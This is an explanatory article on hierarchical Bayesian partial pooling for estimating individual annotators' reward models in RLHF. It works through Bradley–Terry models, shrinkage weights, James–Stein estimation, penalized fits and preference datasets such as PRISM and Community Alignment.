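# Hierarchical Bayesian partial pooling between individual and population reward models

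## What is partial pooling, and why might a reward model need it?

Partial pooling is a statistical method for estimating the same quantity for many people or groups at once. The estimate for each person combines their own data with everyone else's, and relies more on their own data as it accumulates. Statisticians have long used it when some groups have plenty of data and others have almost none. Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, applied it to measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in homes across 85 Minnesota counties, one of which had measurements from only two houses.

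AI developers face a similar problem with reward models. A reward model scores an AI system's responses by how much people will probably like them. Developers usually fit a single reward model to the judgments of many people, some of whom have given hundreds of judgments and some only a handful. These people don't all want the same thing. Partial pooling is one way to estimate a separate reward model for each person while still using everyone else's judgments.

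### How comparisons become a reward

Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI systems on human judgments. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate responses and to filter training data. If the reward model misjudges what some people want, the error affects all of these uses.

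The data for a reward model usually consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and states which response they prefer. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit well with statistical models of choice.

The standard choice model for this purpose is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each response a reward, $r$, and assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

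$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \text{logistic}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1. The difference is 1 and $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, so the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because the model uses only the difference between rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half.

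To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small output layer that produces one number for each prompt and response. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing a loss, which for a single comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\log\,\text{logistic}\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

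where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. In the example above, a person who chooses A adds 0.31 to the total loss, and a person who chooses B adds 1.31. Minimizing the total over many thousands of comparisons pushes up the rewards of responses that people tend to choose and pushes down the rest.

### What the training loss leaves out

The loss has a place for the prompt and for both responses, but none for the person who chose between them. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a paper on correcting reward scores for each annotator separately, notes that the standard objective drops the index that says which annotator gave which answer. (An annotator, or rater, is a person who supplies judgments for training.)

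The omission matters when annotators disagree. If two annotators see the same pair of responses and make opposite choices, the combined loss is lowest when both responses get the same reward. The fitted model then scores them as equally good, which may not be what either annotator thinks.

Suppose that long answers beat short ones in 60% of comparisons. Everyone might lean slightly toward long answers and choose them 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always choose the long answer while the other 40% always choose the short one. If everyone contributes equally, the loss has its minimum at the same reward difference in both cases, about 0.41, so a developer who looks only at the fitted reward cannot tell which case is true.

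Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare the usual practice to assuming a single user with the population's average preferences. In their example, 51% of the audience prefers one response to a subjective question and 49% prefers the other. Always giving the majority's choice leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while alternating in proportion to the votes leaves every user unhappy about half the time.

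Barreto and colleagues then compare two versions of a simple game. In one, the player picks a response before learning which user will judge it, and in the other, the player learns who the user is first. Learning first never does worse on average, provided that the player knows each user's preferences. If 51% of users always prefer response A and the other 49% always prefer response B, a player who picks before learning who the user is can please at most 51% of them, while a player who learns first can please everyone. But if every user would choose A over B 51% of the time, knowing who the user is doesn't help. The value of distinguishing users therefore depends on how much of the variation in answers comes from differences between users rather than from each user's own inconsistency.

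Preference data contain both noise and real disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that annotators work under time pressure and with prompts that may be ambiguous, so some of their choices are close to accidental. Reasonable annotators may also disagree, and some prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful.

Separating the two requires a record of who gave each answer. Barreto and colleagues consider this a small extra requirement, since a code that does not reveal the person's name is enough. The record does not settle how far to trust each person's answers when some people have given so few.

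### Three ways to use one person's answers

Take the preference for long answers again. Suppose many people have compared long answers with short ones of otherwise similar quality, and have chosen the long answer 60% of the time overall. Three of these people, Marta, Owen and Priya, have answered very different numbers of questions. The table shows their invented records and each approach's estimate of how often each person would choose a long answer in future.

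| | Marta | Owen | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons made | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Times the long answer won | 0 (0%) | 16 (80%) | 60 (30%) |
| Complete pooling | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| No pooling | 0% | 80% | 30% |
| Partial pooling | Somewhat below 60% | Between 60% and 80% | Very close to 30% |

Complete pooling fits one reward to everybody's data and ignores who made which choice, as the standard training loss does. It treats all three people as mildly preferring long answers. This is plainly wrong for Priya, who prefers short answers and chose the long one in only 60 of 200 comparisons. Someone who truly chose long answers 60% of the time would pick about 120, and chance would almost never bring that number down to 60.

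A model with no pooling fits each person's reward from that person's data alone. This works well for Priya. For Owen, it estimates a strong preference for long answers, which may be real but may also be partly luck. Owen chose the long answer 16 times out of 20, and about one in twenty people with the ordinary 60% leaning would choose it at least that often.

No pooling does worse with Marta, predicting from only two comparisons that she will never choose a long answer. She chose the short answer both times, and in the Bradley–Terry model a larger reward difference always fits that record better, so no finite difference fits best. Yet a person with the typical preference would choose the short answer twice in a row 16% of the time. Gelman found the same problem in the radon data, where no pooling gave an implausibly high estimate for the county with two measurements. No pooling also can't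 estimate the preferences of a new user who hasn't answered any questions.

Partial pooling estimates each person's reward from both their own data and the population's, weighted by how informative each is. Marta's estimate starts at the population's 60% and moves down only a little, because two answers are weak evidence. Owen's falls somewhere between the population's figure and his own. Priya's stays close to her own record, because 200 answers are strong evidence. A newcomer gets the population's estimate. How far each estimate should move depends on how much people differ and how noisy their answers are, and a formula for the weight gives the exact amount.

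Statisticians usually do partial pooling with a hierarchical model, in which each person's preferences come from a population distribution estimated from the same data. This distribution is the *prior*, the range of preferences plausible for a person before they have answered anything. Combining the prior with the person's answers gives the *posterior*, the revised range. Both depend heavily on the population's *variance*, which is how widely people's preferences are spread, measured as the average squared distance from the mean.

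A case study by the developers of Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, treats complete pooling as the case of zero population variance and no pooling as the case of infinite variance. Partial pooling covers the values in between. The larger the estimated variance, the more each person's estimate depends on their own answers and the less it is pulled toward the population's.

Much of partial pooling's appeal for reward modelling is that a developer need not decide in advance whether people really disagree. The choice matters because, in the theoretical analysis by Barreto and colleagues, when users agree, a model that can distinguish between them may need more training data to reach the same accuracy as one that cannot. Partial pooling should limit this extra data requirement, but only if the data are good enough to estimate the variance between users.

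Choosing between the approaches also requires *held-out data*, which are answers that the analyst leaves out of the fitting and later uses to test the predictions. The Stan case study fits its models to the first 45 at-bats of 18 baseball players and tests them on the rest of the season. Without such a test, the no-pooling approach would tend to look best, because its estimate of 0% matches Marta's two answers perfectly. The problem appears only when she answers a third question.

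### Two datasets that record who answered

Some well-known preference datasets cannot support partial pooling across individuals. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists the older HH dataset as having 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, with no breakdown by individual. Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, attach a stable identifier to each person's answers. Research on individual rewards relies heavily on them, and some studies use both, including *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026).

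For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through an online platform for paid research participants. The sample includes groups matched to census data for the United Kingdom and the United States, but as a whole it leans white, Western and educated. Participants completed a survey about their background and values, then held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics of their own choosing. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two touching on their values and two on something controversial in their community.

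At the start of each conversation, up to four models responded to the participant's message. The participant rated each response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 without displaying the number. In later turns, the participant rated two responses from whichever model had scored highest. PRISM contains 68,371 of these ratings, which researchers can convert into pairwise comparisons by checking which response scored higher. Each rating has a pseudonymous code that links it to the participant's other ratings and survey answers.

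Kirk and colleagues instructed the models in PRISM to keep their responses to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not sway the ratings. This limits what we can learn from PRISM about the example of Marta, Owen and Priya, because a participant's taste for long answers would have had little chance to appear.

Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset is considerably larger, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. (The same paper reports a separate survey of 15,000 people, who are not the dataset's annotators.) Annotators chose their favourite of four responses, so each choice implies three pairwise comparisons, between the favourite and each of the others. The conversations had two to four turns, and some began with a prompt from the researchers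 and others with the annotator's own.

Zhang and colleagues also generated the four responses differently. They worried that language models by default produce candidates too similar to reveal differences in people's values, so they prompted one model to write several responses at once that would represent diverse values. Every conversation in the dataset has an annotator identifier.

The two datasets differ most in how much data they have on each person. Zhang and colleagues count a median of 19 comparisons per participant in PRISM, close to Owen's position in the example, and 67 per annotator in Community Alignment. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has a single judge. In Community Alignment, at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so we can see where people disagree about the same responses.

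## How far should one person's estimate be pulled toward the population?

When people give numerical ratings with normally distributed errors, the right amount of pull toward the population has an exact formula. Pairwise comparisons require an approximation, so ratings are easier to start with.

Suppose people score long answers on a scale from 1 to 100. Each person has a true value, which is the average score they would give over a very large number of long answers. We want to estimate the true value for Ines, who has rated only a few.

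### A formula for the weight

The model has two layers. In the upper layer, each person's true value, $\theta$, is the population mean plus an individual deviation:

$$\theta = \mu + b, \qquad b \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

The notation means that $b$ follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. This is the between-person variance. In the lower layer, the person gives $n$ ratings, each equal to the true value plus an independent error:

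$$y_j = \theta + e_j, \qquad e_j \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noise variance, $\sigma^2$, describes how widely one person's ratings scatter around that person's true value. For now, we treat $\mu$, $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ as known.

Independent errors partly cancel, so the average of Ines's ratings, $\bar{y}$, has an error variance of only $\sigma^2/n$. To get the posterior, we multiply the prior for $\theta$ by the probability of her ratings given $\theta$. Both are bell curves, so their exponents add:

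$$p(\theta \mid \text{ratings}) \propto \exp\left\{-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(\theta - \mu)^2}{\tau^2} + \frac{n(\bar{y} - \theta)^2}{\sigma^2}\right]\right\}$$

The expression in square brackets is quadratic in $\theta$, which makes the posterior another bell curve. Its mean is the value of $\theta$ that makes the bracket smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\theta - \mu}{\tau^2} = \frac{n(\bar{y} - \theta)}{\sigma^2}$$

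and solving for $\theta$ gives the estimate:

$$\hat{\theta} = \omega\,\bar{y} + (1 - \omega)\,\mu, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n} = \frac{n}{n + k}, \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

The shrinkage weight, $\omega$, is the share of the estimate that comes from Ines's own ratings. Lindley and Smith (1972), in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, describe the estimate as a weighted average in which each part's weight is inversely proportional to its variance.

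The ratio $k$ is the number of ratings at which Ines's own average and the population mean count equally. The estimate also equals $(n\bar{y} + k\mu)/(n + k)$, the plain average of her $n$ real ratings and $k$ imaginary ratings of $\mu$. *Hierarchical Modeling and Shrinkage for User Session Length Prediction in Media Streaming* (Dedieu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2018) uses the same ratio to predict how long a listener's session on a music service will last.

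For example, if the population mean is 60 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 10 between people and 20 for the noise, then $k$ is 400/100, or 4. The table shows the estimate for Ines if her ratings average 80, and the expected squared error of each approach for people in general.

| Ratings given | Weight on own ratings | Estimate for Ines | Error, complete pooling | Error, no pooling | Error, partial pooling |
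|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 64 | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 76 | 100 | 25 | 20 |

Complete pooling guesses 60 for everyone, so its expected squared error is always $\tau^2$. No pooling has an error of $\sigma^2/n$, which is dreadful after one rating and quite good after 16. Partial pooling makes both kinds of error, each in reduced form. Its expected squared error is

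$$\omega^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (1 - \omega)^2\,\tau^2$$

and with the weight above this simplifies to $\sigma^2/(n + k)$. The benefit is greatest at the half-weight count. With four ratings, complete pooling and no pooling do equally badly and partial pooling halves the error of both. With one rating or 16, it improves on the better of the two by only a fifth.

These errors are averages over the whole population, and pooling can make the estimate less accurate for a person whose true value is far from 60.

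The averages also depend on having the right value of $\tau^2$. Lindley and Smith showed that partial pooling still has a lower average error than no pooling as long as the actual variance of people's true values is below $2\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$, in the notation used here. After four ratings, the limit in our example is 300, three times the variance we assumed.

Lindley and Smith were more worried about a different assumption, which they call exchangeability. Under this assumption, the analyst has no reason, before seeing any ratings, to expect one person's true value to be higher than another's. Their example is a field trial with both control and experimental crop varieties. Pulling all of them toward one mean would make little sense, but an analyst could pool the controls and the experimental varieties separately. Similarly, if we already knew that two groups of annotators had different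 average tastes, we could give each group its own $\mu$.

### Several tastes at once

People have more than one taste, and a reward model needs to capture several. Let $\beta$ be the list of weights that one person places on various attributes of a response, such as its length and formality. These lists vary across people around a list of population means, $\mu$, with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the between-person variance of each taste, and the other entries record how far each pair of tastes goes together. If $X$ is a table with a row for each response the person rated and a column for each attribute, Lindley and Smith's estimate is

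$$\hat{\beta} = \left(\frac{X^{\top}X}{\sigma^2} + \Sigma^{-1}\right)^{-1}\left(\frac{X^{\top}y}{\sigma^2} + \Sigma^{-1}\mu\right)$$

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, a paper on predicting shoppers' yogurt purchases, write it in a form closer to the single-taste formula:

$$\hat{\beta} = (I - B)\,\hat{\beta}_{\text{own}} + B\,\mu, \qquad B = \left(I + \frac{\Sigma X^{\top}X}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}$$

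Here $\hat{\beta}_{\text{own}}$ is the estimate from the person's data alone, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The matrix $I - B$ corresponds to $\omega$. With plenty of informative data, $B$ approaches zero and the pooled estimate approaches the person's own, while with almost no data, $B$ approaches $I$ and the pooled estimate approaches the population mean. Liu and Zhang note that the formula is only approximate when the data are choices, because the logistic function then replaces the bell curve.

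A matrix can do something that a single number cannot, which is to let evidence about one taste change the estimate of another. Suppose Ines has given four ratings to long answers, averaging 80, and has never rated an answer containing a worked example. Scores for worked examples have a population mean of 50 and the same standard deviation of 10, and across people the two tastes have a correlation of 0.6. The weight matrix is then

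$$I - B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ines's ratings of long answers are 20 points above the mean. The top row moves her estimate for long answers up by half of that, to 70, as before. The bottom row moves her estimate for worked examples up by 0.3 × 20, from 50 to 56, although she has never rated one. If the tastes were uncorrelated, the 0.3 would be zero and the estimate would stay at 50. The indirect evidence is fairly weak, reducing the variance of her taste for worked examples from 100 to 82, whereas the four direct ratings cut the variance for long answers from 100 to 50.

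Using these correlations requires estimating $\Sigma$, which has three distinct entries for two attributes and 55 for ten. Lindley and Smith admitted that they had no entirely satisfactory way to estimate such a matrix. Sometimes an analyst can safely ignore the correlations. For each PRISM participant, Raj fits a slope and an offset that convert a shared model's reward into that person's ratings. The correlation between slopes and offsets was only 0.09, so Raj shrinks the two separately with the single-number formula.

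Lindley and Smith report that Novick, Jackson, Thayer and Cole tested the several-attribute method on data from 22 American colleges. The task was to predict students' grades from four admission tests, whose best weights might differ between colleges. They fitted the weights to students from 1968 and predicted the grades of students from 1969. With all the 1968 data, between 105 and 739 students per college, pooling reduced the mean squared error only from 0.5596 to 0.5502. With a random quarter of the students, it reduced the error from 0.6208 to 0.5603, so pooling a quarter of the data did almost as well as fitting each college separately to all of it. This is only one dataset, but the result is consistent with the formula, under which pooling should matter less as each college's own data accumulate.

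### Estimating how much people differ

In practice the analyst has to estimate $\tau^2$, and the variance of people's raw averages overestimates it. If everyone in our example rated four long answers, that variance would be about 200, with 100 from real differences between people and 100 from noise.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the noise. This is a *method of moments* estimate, so called because it matches a feature of the data, here the variance, to its expected value under the model:

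$$\hat{\tau}^2 = \max\left(0,\; s^2 - \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2}{n}\right)$$

Here $s^2$ is the observed variance of people's average ratings, and $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is estimated from the scatter of each person's ratings around their own average. When people have given different numbers of ratings, the analyst can instead subtract the average of their sampling variances, as Raj does.

The maximum is needed because the subtraction can give a negative number. If people's averages had a variance of 90 and the expected noise was 100, the estimate would be −10, which is impossible for a variance. The maximum sets it to zero, and everyone then gets the population mean, but this doesn't prove that people agree. Lindley and Smith point out that data contain little information about $\tau^2$ when it is small compared with the noise, so this step can easily erase real but modest differences.

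Dedieu and colleagues estimate $\tau^2$ slightly differently. They take two ratings from the same person, subtract the population mean from each, and multiply the results. The errors in the two ratings are independent, so they average out over many such products, leaving the average square of the deviation that both ratings share, which is $\tau^2$. A person must give at least two ratings to contribute, but Dedieu and colleagues note that the estimate converges on the true value as the number of people grows, even if most of them give only a few. This is encouraging for reward modelling, where many lightly used accounts are easier to get than a few heavily used ones.

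Another option is to choose the variances that make the observed data most probable, after averaging over the values each person's preferences might take. *IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) does this for a phone app that learns when to send suggestions for physical activity. In the paper's simulations, the system recalculates the variances every seven days, so the amount of pooling changes as evidence about the users accumulates.

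Moderate errors in estimating $\tau^2$ do little harm. In our example with four ratings each, an estimate 10% too high raises the expected squared error by about 0.2%, and one twice the correct value raises it by 11%. The correct weight minimizes the expected squared error, and the error curve is nearly flat around that minimum, so small changes in the weight hardly matter. Raj tested this with a simulation modelled on PRISM's 1,394 usable participants. Estimating the variance from the data increased the error by about 0.2% on average, compared with knowing the variance in advance.

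All of these methods are forms of empirical Bayes, which treats the estimated population distribution as known. Full Bayes instead gives $\mu$, $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ prior distributions and averages each person's estimate over the plausible values of these parameters. The two approaches differ most when the data provide little information about $\tau^2$. When empirical Bayes cuts off its estimate of $\tau^2$ at zero, it erases all individual differences. Full Bayes still allows for a small positive variance, so each person's answers keep a little influence. It also accounts better for uncertainty by including the uncertainty in the parameters themselves.

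The distinction matters less with more people. Dedieu and colleagues give a formula for the extra error from estimating the variance when the mean is known. For $m$ people, the extra error is $2/(mA^2)$ times the error with known variance, where $A^2$ is the ratio of the between-person variance to the noise in one person's average. In our example, that ratio is 1 after four ratings, so the extra error is 10% with 20 people and 0.2% with 1,000.

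### What James and Stein proved

So far the case for pooling has assumed that people's true values follow a bell curve. Charles Stein proved in 1955 that pooling can reduce the total error without this assumption, and he and Willard James later gave a simple version of the result. Efron and Morris (1975) explain and test this version in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*.

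Suppose we have one average, $X_i$, for each of $m$ people. The averages have independent normal errors with the same known variance, and we choose units that make this variance 1. The true values can be any numbers at all. Pick a fixed guess, $\mu$, and estimate each person's true value by

$$\hat{\theta}_i = \mu + \left(1 - \frac{m - 2}{S}\right)(X_i - \mu), \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{m}(X_i - \mu)^2$$

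If there are three or more people, the expected total squared error of these estimates is lower than that of the raw averages, whatever the true values are. The raw averages have an expected total of $m$. The James–Stein total is at most

$$m - \frac{(m-2)^2}{m - 2 + \sum_i(\theta_i - \mu)^2}$$

If everyone's true value equals the guess, the expected total is 2, however many people there are. As the true values move away from the guess, the gain shrinks toward zero but never becomes a loss. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, note that the improvement holds for shrinkage toward any constant values, so the guess doesn't have to be sensible.

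The James–Stein rule is partial pooling with a weight estimated from the data. If the true values follow a bell curve around $\mu$, the fraction $(m-2)/S$ is an unbiased estimate of $1 - \omega$, the weight on the population. A weight fixed in advance can make estimates much worse if people are much more diverse than the analyst assumed. In the James–Stein rule, greater diversity makes $S$ larger, which weakens the pull toward $\mu$.

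If $S$ is smaller than $m - 2$, the multiplier becomes negative and pushes estimates past $\mu$. Setting it to zero when this happens always lowers the expected total error. Analysts usually shrink toward the average of the data rather than a fixed guess, which changes $m - 2$ to $m - 3$ and raises the minimum number of people from three to four.

However, the theorem applies only to the total error. Efron and Morris warn that pooling can multiply one person's expected squared error by as much as about $m/4$.

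Efron and Morris tried the method on the baseball data that the Stan case study also uses, predicting each player's batting average (hits divided by at-bats) for the rest of the 1970 season after his first 45 at-bats. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, because an extreme case should be hard for a method that pulls everyone toward the middle. Before applying the method, they transformed the averages so that each had an error variance of about 1.

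On this scale, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56, close to the expected value of 18 for 18 players. The James–Stein estimates had a total of 5.01, smaller by a factor of 3.5, and were closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. The estimated weight on a player's own record was only 0.209. This implies a half-weight count of about 170 at-bats, so 45 at-bats gave the analysts rather little information about any one player.

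Thurman Munson started badly, batting .178. Pooling raised his predicted average to .244, and he went on to hit .316. Clemente was one of the three players for whom pooling did worse. It lowered his predicted average from .400 to .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the pooled prediction missed by slightly more than the raw one.

The players all had the same number of at-bats, which the simple James–Stein rule requires. Annotators rarely give the same number of ratings, so their situation is closer to Efron and Morris's second example, which concerns rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, among 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. Some cities had far more precise measurements than others. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above what its residents' ages would predict, but with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and pooling cut its figure to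 3.5%. The next city was 21% above with a standard error of only 4 points, and pooling lowered its figure only to 19%, so the two cities swapped places. Pooling toward one mean keeps everyone in the same order if they have equal amounts of data, but otherwise it can change who appears to have the strongest preference.

### The same estimate as a penalized fit

Engineers who have never used a hierarchical model may have computed the same estimate under another name. *Ridge regression* fits a model to data while adding a penalty for large parameters, to stop it from chasing noise. If the penalty applies to the distance from the population mean, the fit for Ines minimizes

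$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \theta)^2 + k\,(\theta - \mu)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(n\bar{y} + k\mu)/(n + k)$, which is the posterior mean, and the penalty strength $k$ is the half-weight count. Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser, in *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*, derive the same correspondence for a penalty that pulls toward zero, with strength equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. (Conjoint analysis is a market research technique that infers people's tastes from how they rate or choose between product descriptions.) With several attributes, the matching penalty is $\sigma^2(\beta - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\beta - \mu)$, which also accounts for correlated tastes.

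A developer can therefore add partial pooling to an ordinary training loss with one extra term, without writing down any probability distributions. The term still amounts to an assumption about how much people differ. With a noise variance of 400, a penalty of 4 matches a between-person standard deviation of 10 points. A penalty of 40 matches a standard deviation of about 3, and Ines would need 40 ratings before her own average made up half of her estimate.

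The formula sums the errors over a person's ratings, but much training software averages them. If the loss for each person is an average and the penalty is a constant $c$, the weight on the person's own data is $1/(1 + c)$ regardless of how many ratings they have given, so someone with 200 ratings is pulled toward the population as strongly as someone with two. Dividing the penalty by the person's number of ratings corrects this.

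Bayesians choose the penalty by estimating the variances or stating prior beliefs about them. Toubia and colleagues describe the machine-learning alternative, cross-validation. For each candidate penalty, the analyst sets aside one of each respondent's answers, fits everyone's parameters to the remaining answers, and predicts the ones set aside. After repeating this for each question, the analyst keeps the penalty with the smallest prediction error. This helps avoid a penalty so small that the model typically overfits, or so large that the estimates don't reflect what people said.

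In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation*, Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia (2007) built a method that shrinks each person's estimates toward a population mean, as hierarchical Bayes does. They found that the two methods shrink estimates by different amounts and so differ in accuracy. The two are algebraically equivalent only when they use the same penalty.

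The penalized fit also produces only a single number, which is 70 for Ines after four ratings. The posterior also gives the uncertainty, with a standard deviation of about 7 and a 95% probability that the true value is between 56 and 84.

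## What does partial pooling look like for pairwise comparisons?

A pairwise comparison records only which response won, so it carries less information than a rating. The upper layer of the model can stay the same, with each person's taste equal to a population mean plus an individual deviation. In the lower layer, the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model replaces the bell curve used for rating errors.

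### The hierarchical Bradley–Terry model

Suppose we describe each response by a list of features, such as its length or its use of bullet points, and let $x$ be the features of response A minus those of response B. If a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, the probability that person $u$ prefers A is

$$P(u \text{ prefers A to B}) = \text{logistic}\big((\mu + b_u)\cdot x\big), \qquad b_u \sim N(0, \Sigma)$$

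The symbols $\mu$, $b_u$ and $\Sigma$ mean the same as they do for ratings, but the weights are now in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. Someone with a weight of 0.5 on long answers would choose a long answer over an otherwise identical short one 62% of the time.

Analysts can choose the features themselves or learn them from the data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, trained a small neural network to find 32 recurring differences between paired responses, about four of which are present in an average pair. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects people's choices. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, while making the answer depend on the user's circumstances raised it by 1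 point. The hierarchical model also estimates how much the weights vary between people, so it can show whether an average near zero results from opposite preferences canceling out.

Readable features lose some information. Across seven datasets, the features from Movva and colleagues achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance. A developer can instead use the language model's own internal features, since a reward model's output layer usually computes a weighted sum of them.

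Because $x$ is a difference, anything that raises a person's reward for both responses equally cancels out. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all. For the same reason, a person's age or nationality can affect the prediction only by changing the weight on some feature. In Cattelan's main example, 303 students in Vienna compared six European business schools, and those who knew Spanish were more inclined to choose Barcelona. An analyst can include known differences like this in the mean and use $b_u$ for the rest.

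### One model from two fields

Psychologists and economists developed this model separately. In psychology, paired comparisons go back to Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s, but analysts mostly used them to rank objects. In *Two-level linear paired comparison models* (2002), Tsai and Böckenholt wrote that researchers had only recently noticed that the same data also show how people differ.

Ulf Böckenholt had addressed this a year earlier in *Hierarchical modeling of paired comparison data* (2001), which extended Duncan Luce's model of individual choice to a population. In Cattelan's account, each person's value for an object is the sum of an average value, the effects of any known characteristics, and a normally distributed personal deviation. Böckenholt also showed that standard software for multilevel models could fit the model.

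Economists call their version the mixed logit. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, trace it to two papers from 1980. A person with weights $\alpha$ chooses option $i$ from a set of options with a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha\cdot x_i}$, and the weights vary across people according to a distribution $G$:

$$P(i) = \int \frac{e^{\alpha\cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\cdot x_j}}\, dG(\alpha)$$

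With only two options, A and B, we can divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{\alpha\cdot x_A}$:

$$\frac{e^{\alpha\cdot x_A}}{e^{\alpha\cdot x_A} + e^{\alpha\cdot x_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\cdot(x_A - x_B)}} = \text{logistic}\big(\alpha\cdot(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

If $G$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, this is the hierarchical Bradley–Terry model. McFadden and Train use the record of who answered by multiplying the probabilities of each person's choices before averaging over $\alpha$, because the same weights apply to all of that person's choices.

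The connection lets reward modellers use decades of work on estimating and testing choice models. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that the usual reward model is already a binary logit, economists' standard model of a choice between two options. This version omits the integral and gives everyone the same weights.

In a *random utility model*, people choose the option they value most, but the analyst cannot observe everything that affects those values. McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can match the choice probabilities of any such model as closely as we like, provided that values change smoothly with the options' attributes and exact ties never happen.

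The theorem is weaker support for the hierarchical Bradley–Terry model than it may seem, because it allows the analyst to invent new features and give the weights any distribution. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022) notes that the proof relies on polynomials of arbitrarily high degree. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) distinguishes the general mixed logit from the version in which value is a weighted sum of given features. The latter is less flexible, but economists use it widely because data can determine its parameters.

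McFadden and Train admit their theorem gives no practical guidance on which distribution to choose or how many terms to include, though they cite simulations in which fairly simple choices captured complicated patterns. A model with ten features and a bell curve may therefore fit badly. If half of users love bullet points and half hate them, a bell curve wrongly puts most people in the middle. McFadden and Train also let $G$ consist of a few distinct types of people, which would suit this case better.

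### What varies in the model

Several models are called Bradley–Terry with random effects, but they pool different things. In the table, $v$ is a random deviation for a particular response and $s_u$ is a positive number for each person.

| What varies | Chance of preferring A to B | What the variation represents |
|---|---|---|
| Items | $\text{logistic}(\mu\cdot x + v_A - v_B)$ | A response is better or worse than its features predict, for everyone |
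| Items, for each person | $\text{logistic}(\mu\cdot x + v_{uA} - v_{uB})$ | One person particularly likes or dislikes a response |
| Attribute weights | $\text{logistic}((\mu + b_u)\cdot x)$ | One person cares more or less about a feature |
| Consistency | $\text{logistic}(s_u\,\mu\cdot x)$ | One person follows the shared preferences more or less reliably |

Turner and Firth (2020), in *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, describe software that puts random effects on items. One of their examples uses body length to predict which lizard wins a fight. The item effects had a standard deviation of 1.1, so lizards of the same length still differed greatly in fighting ability. Applied to responses, this model would pool information about response quality but would not estimate differences between users.

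Böckenholt's model gives each person a separate deviation for each item. This works when many people compare the same few items, as the Vienna students did with six schools. It is less useful for a reward model, which must score responses that nobody has seen before. A person's deviations in the attribute weights carry over to new responses, because those responses have the same kinds of features.

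Separate deviations for each item are also hard to interpret. Only differences between items' values affect choices, so different covariance matrices can imply exactly the same behaviour. Cattelan gives a three-item example of two matrices that predict the same choices. In one, people's values for the items are uncorrelated, while in the other, the values for the second and third items have a correlation of about 0.27. No number of comparisons could show which matrix is right, so an analyst has to fix some of the entries by convention and should not treat the resulting correlations as findings about people.

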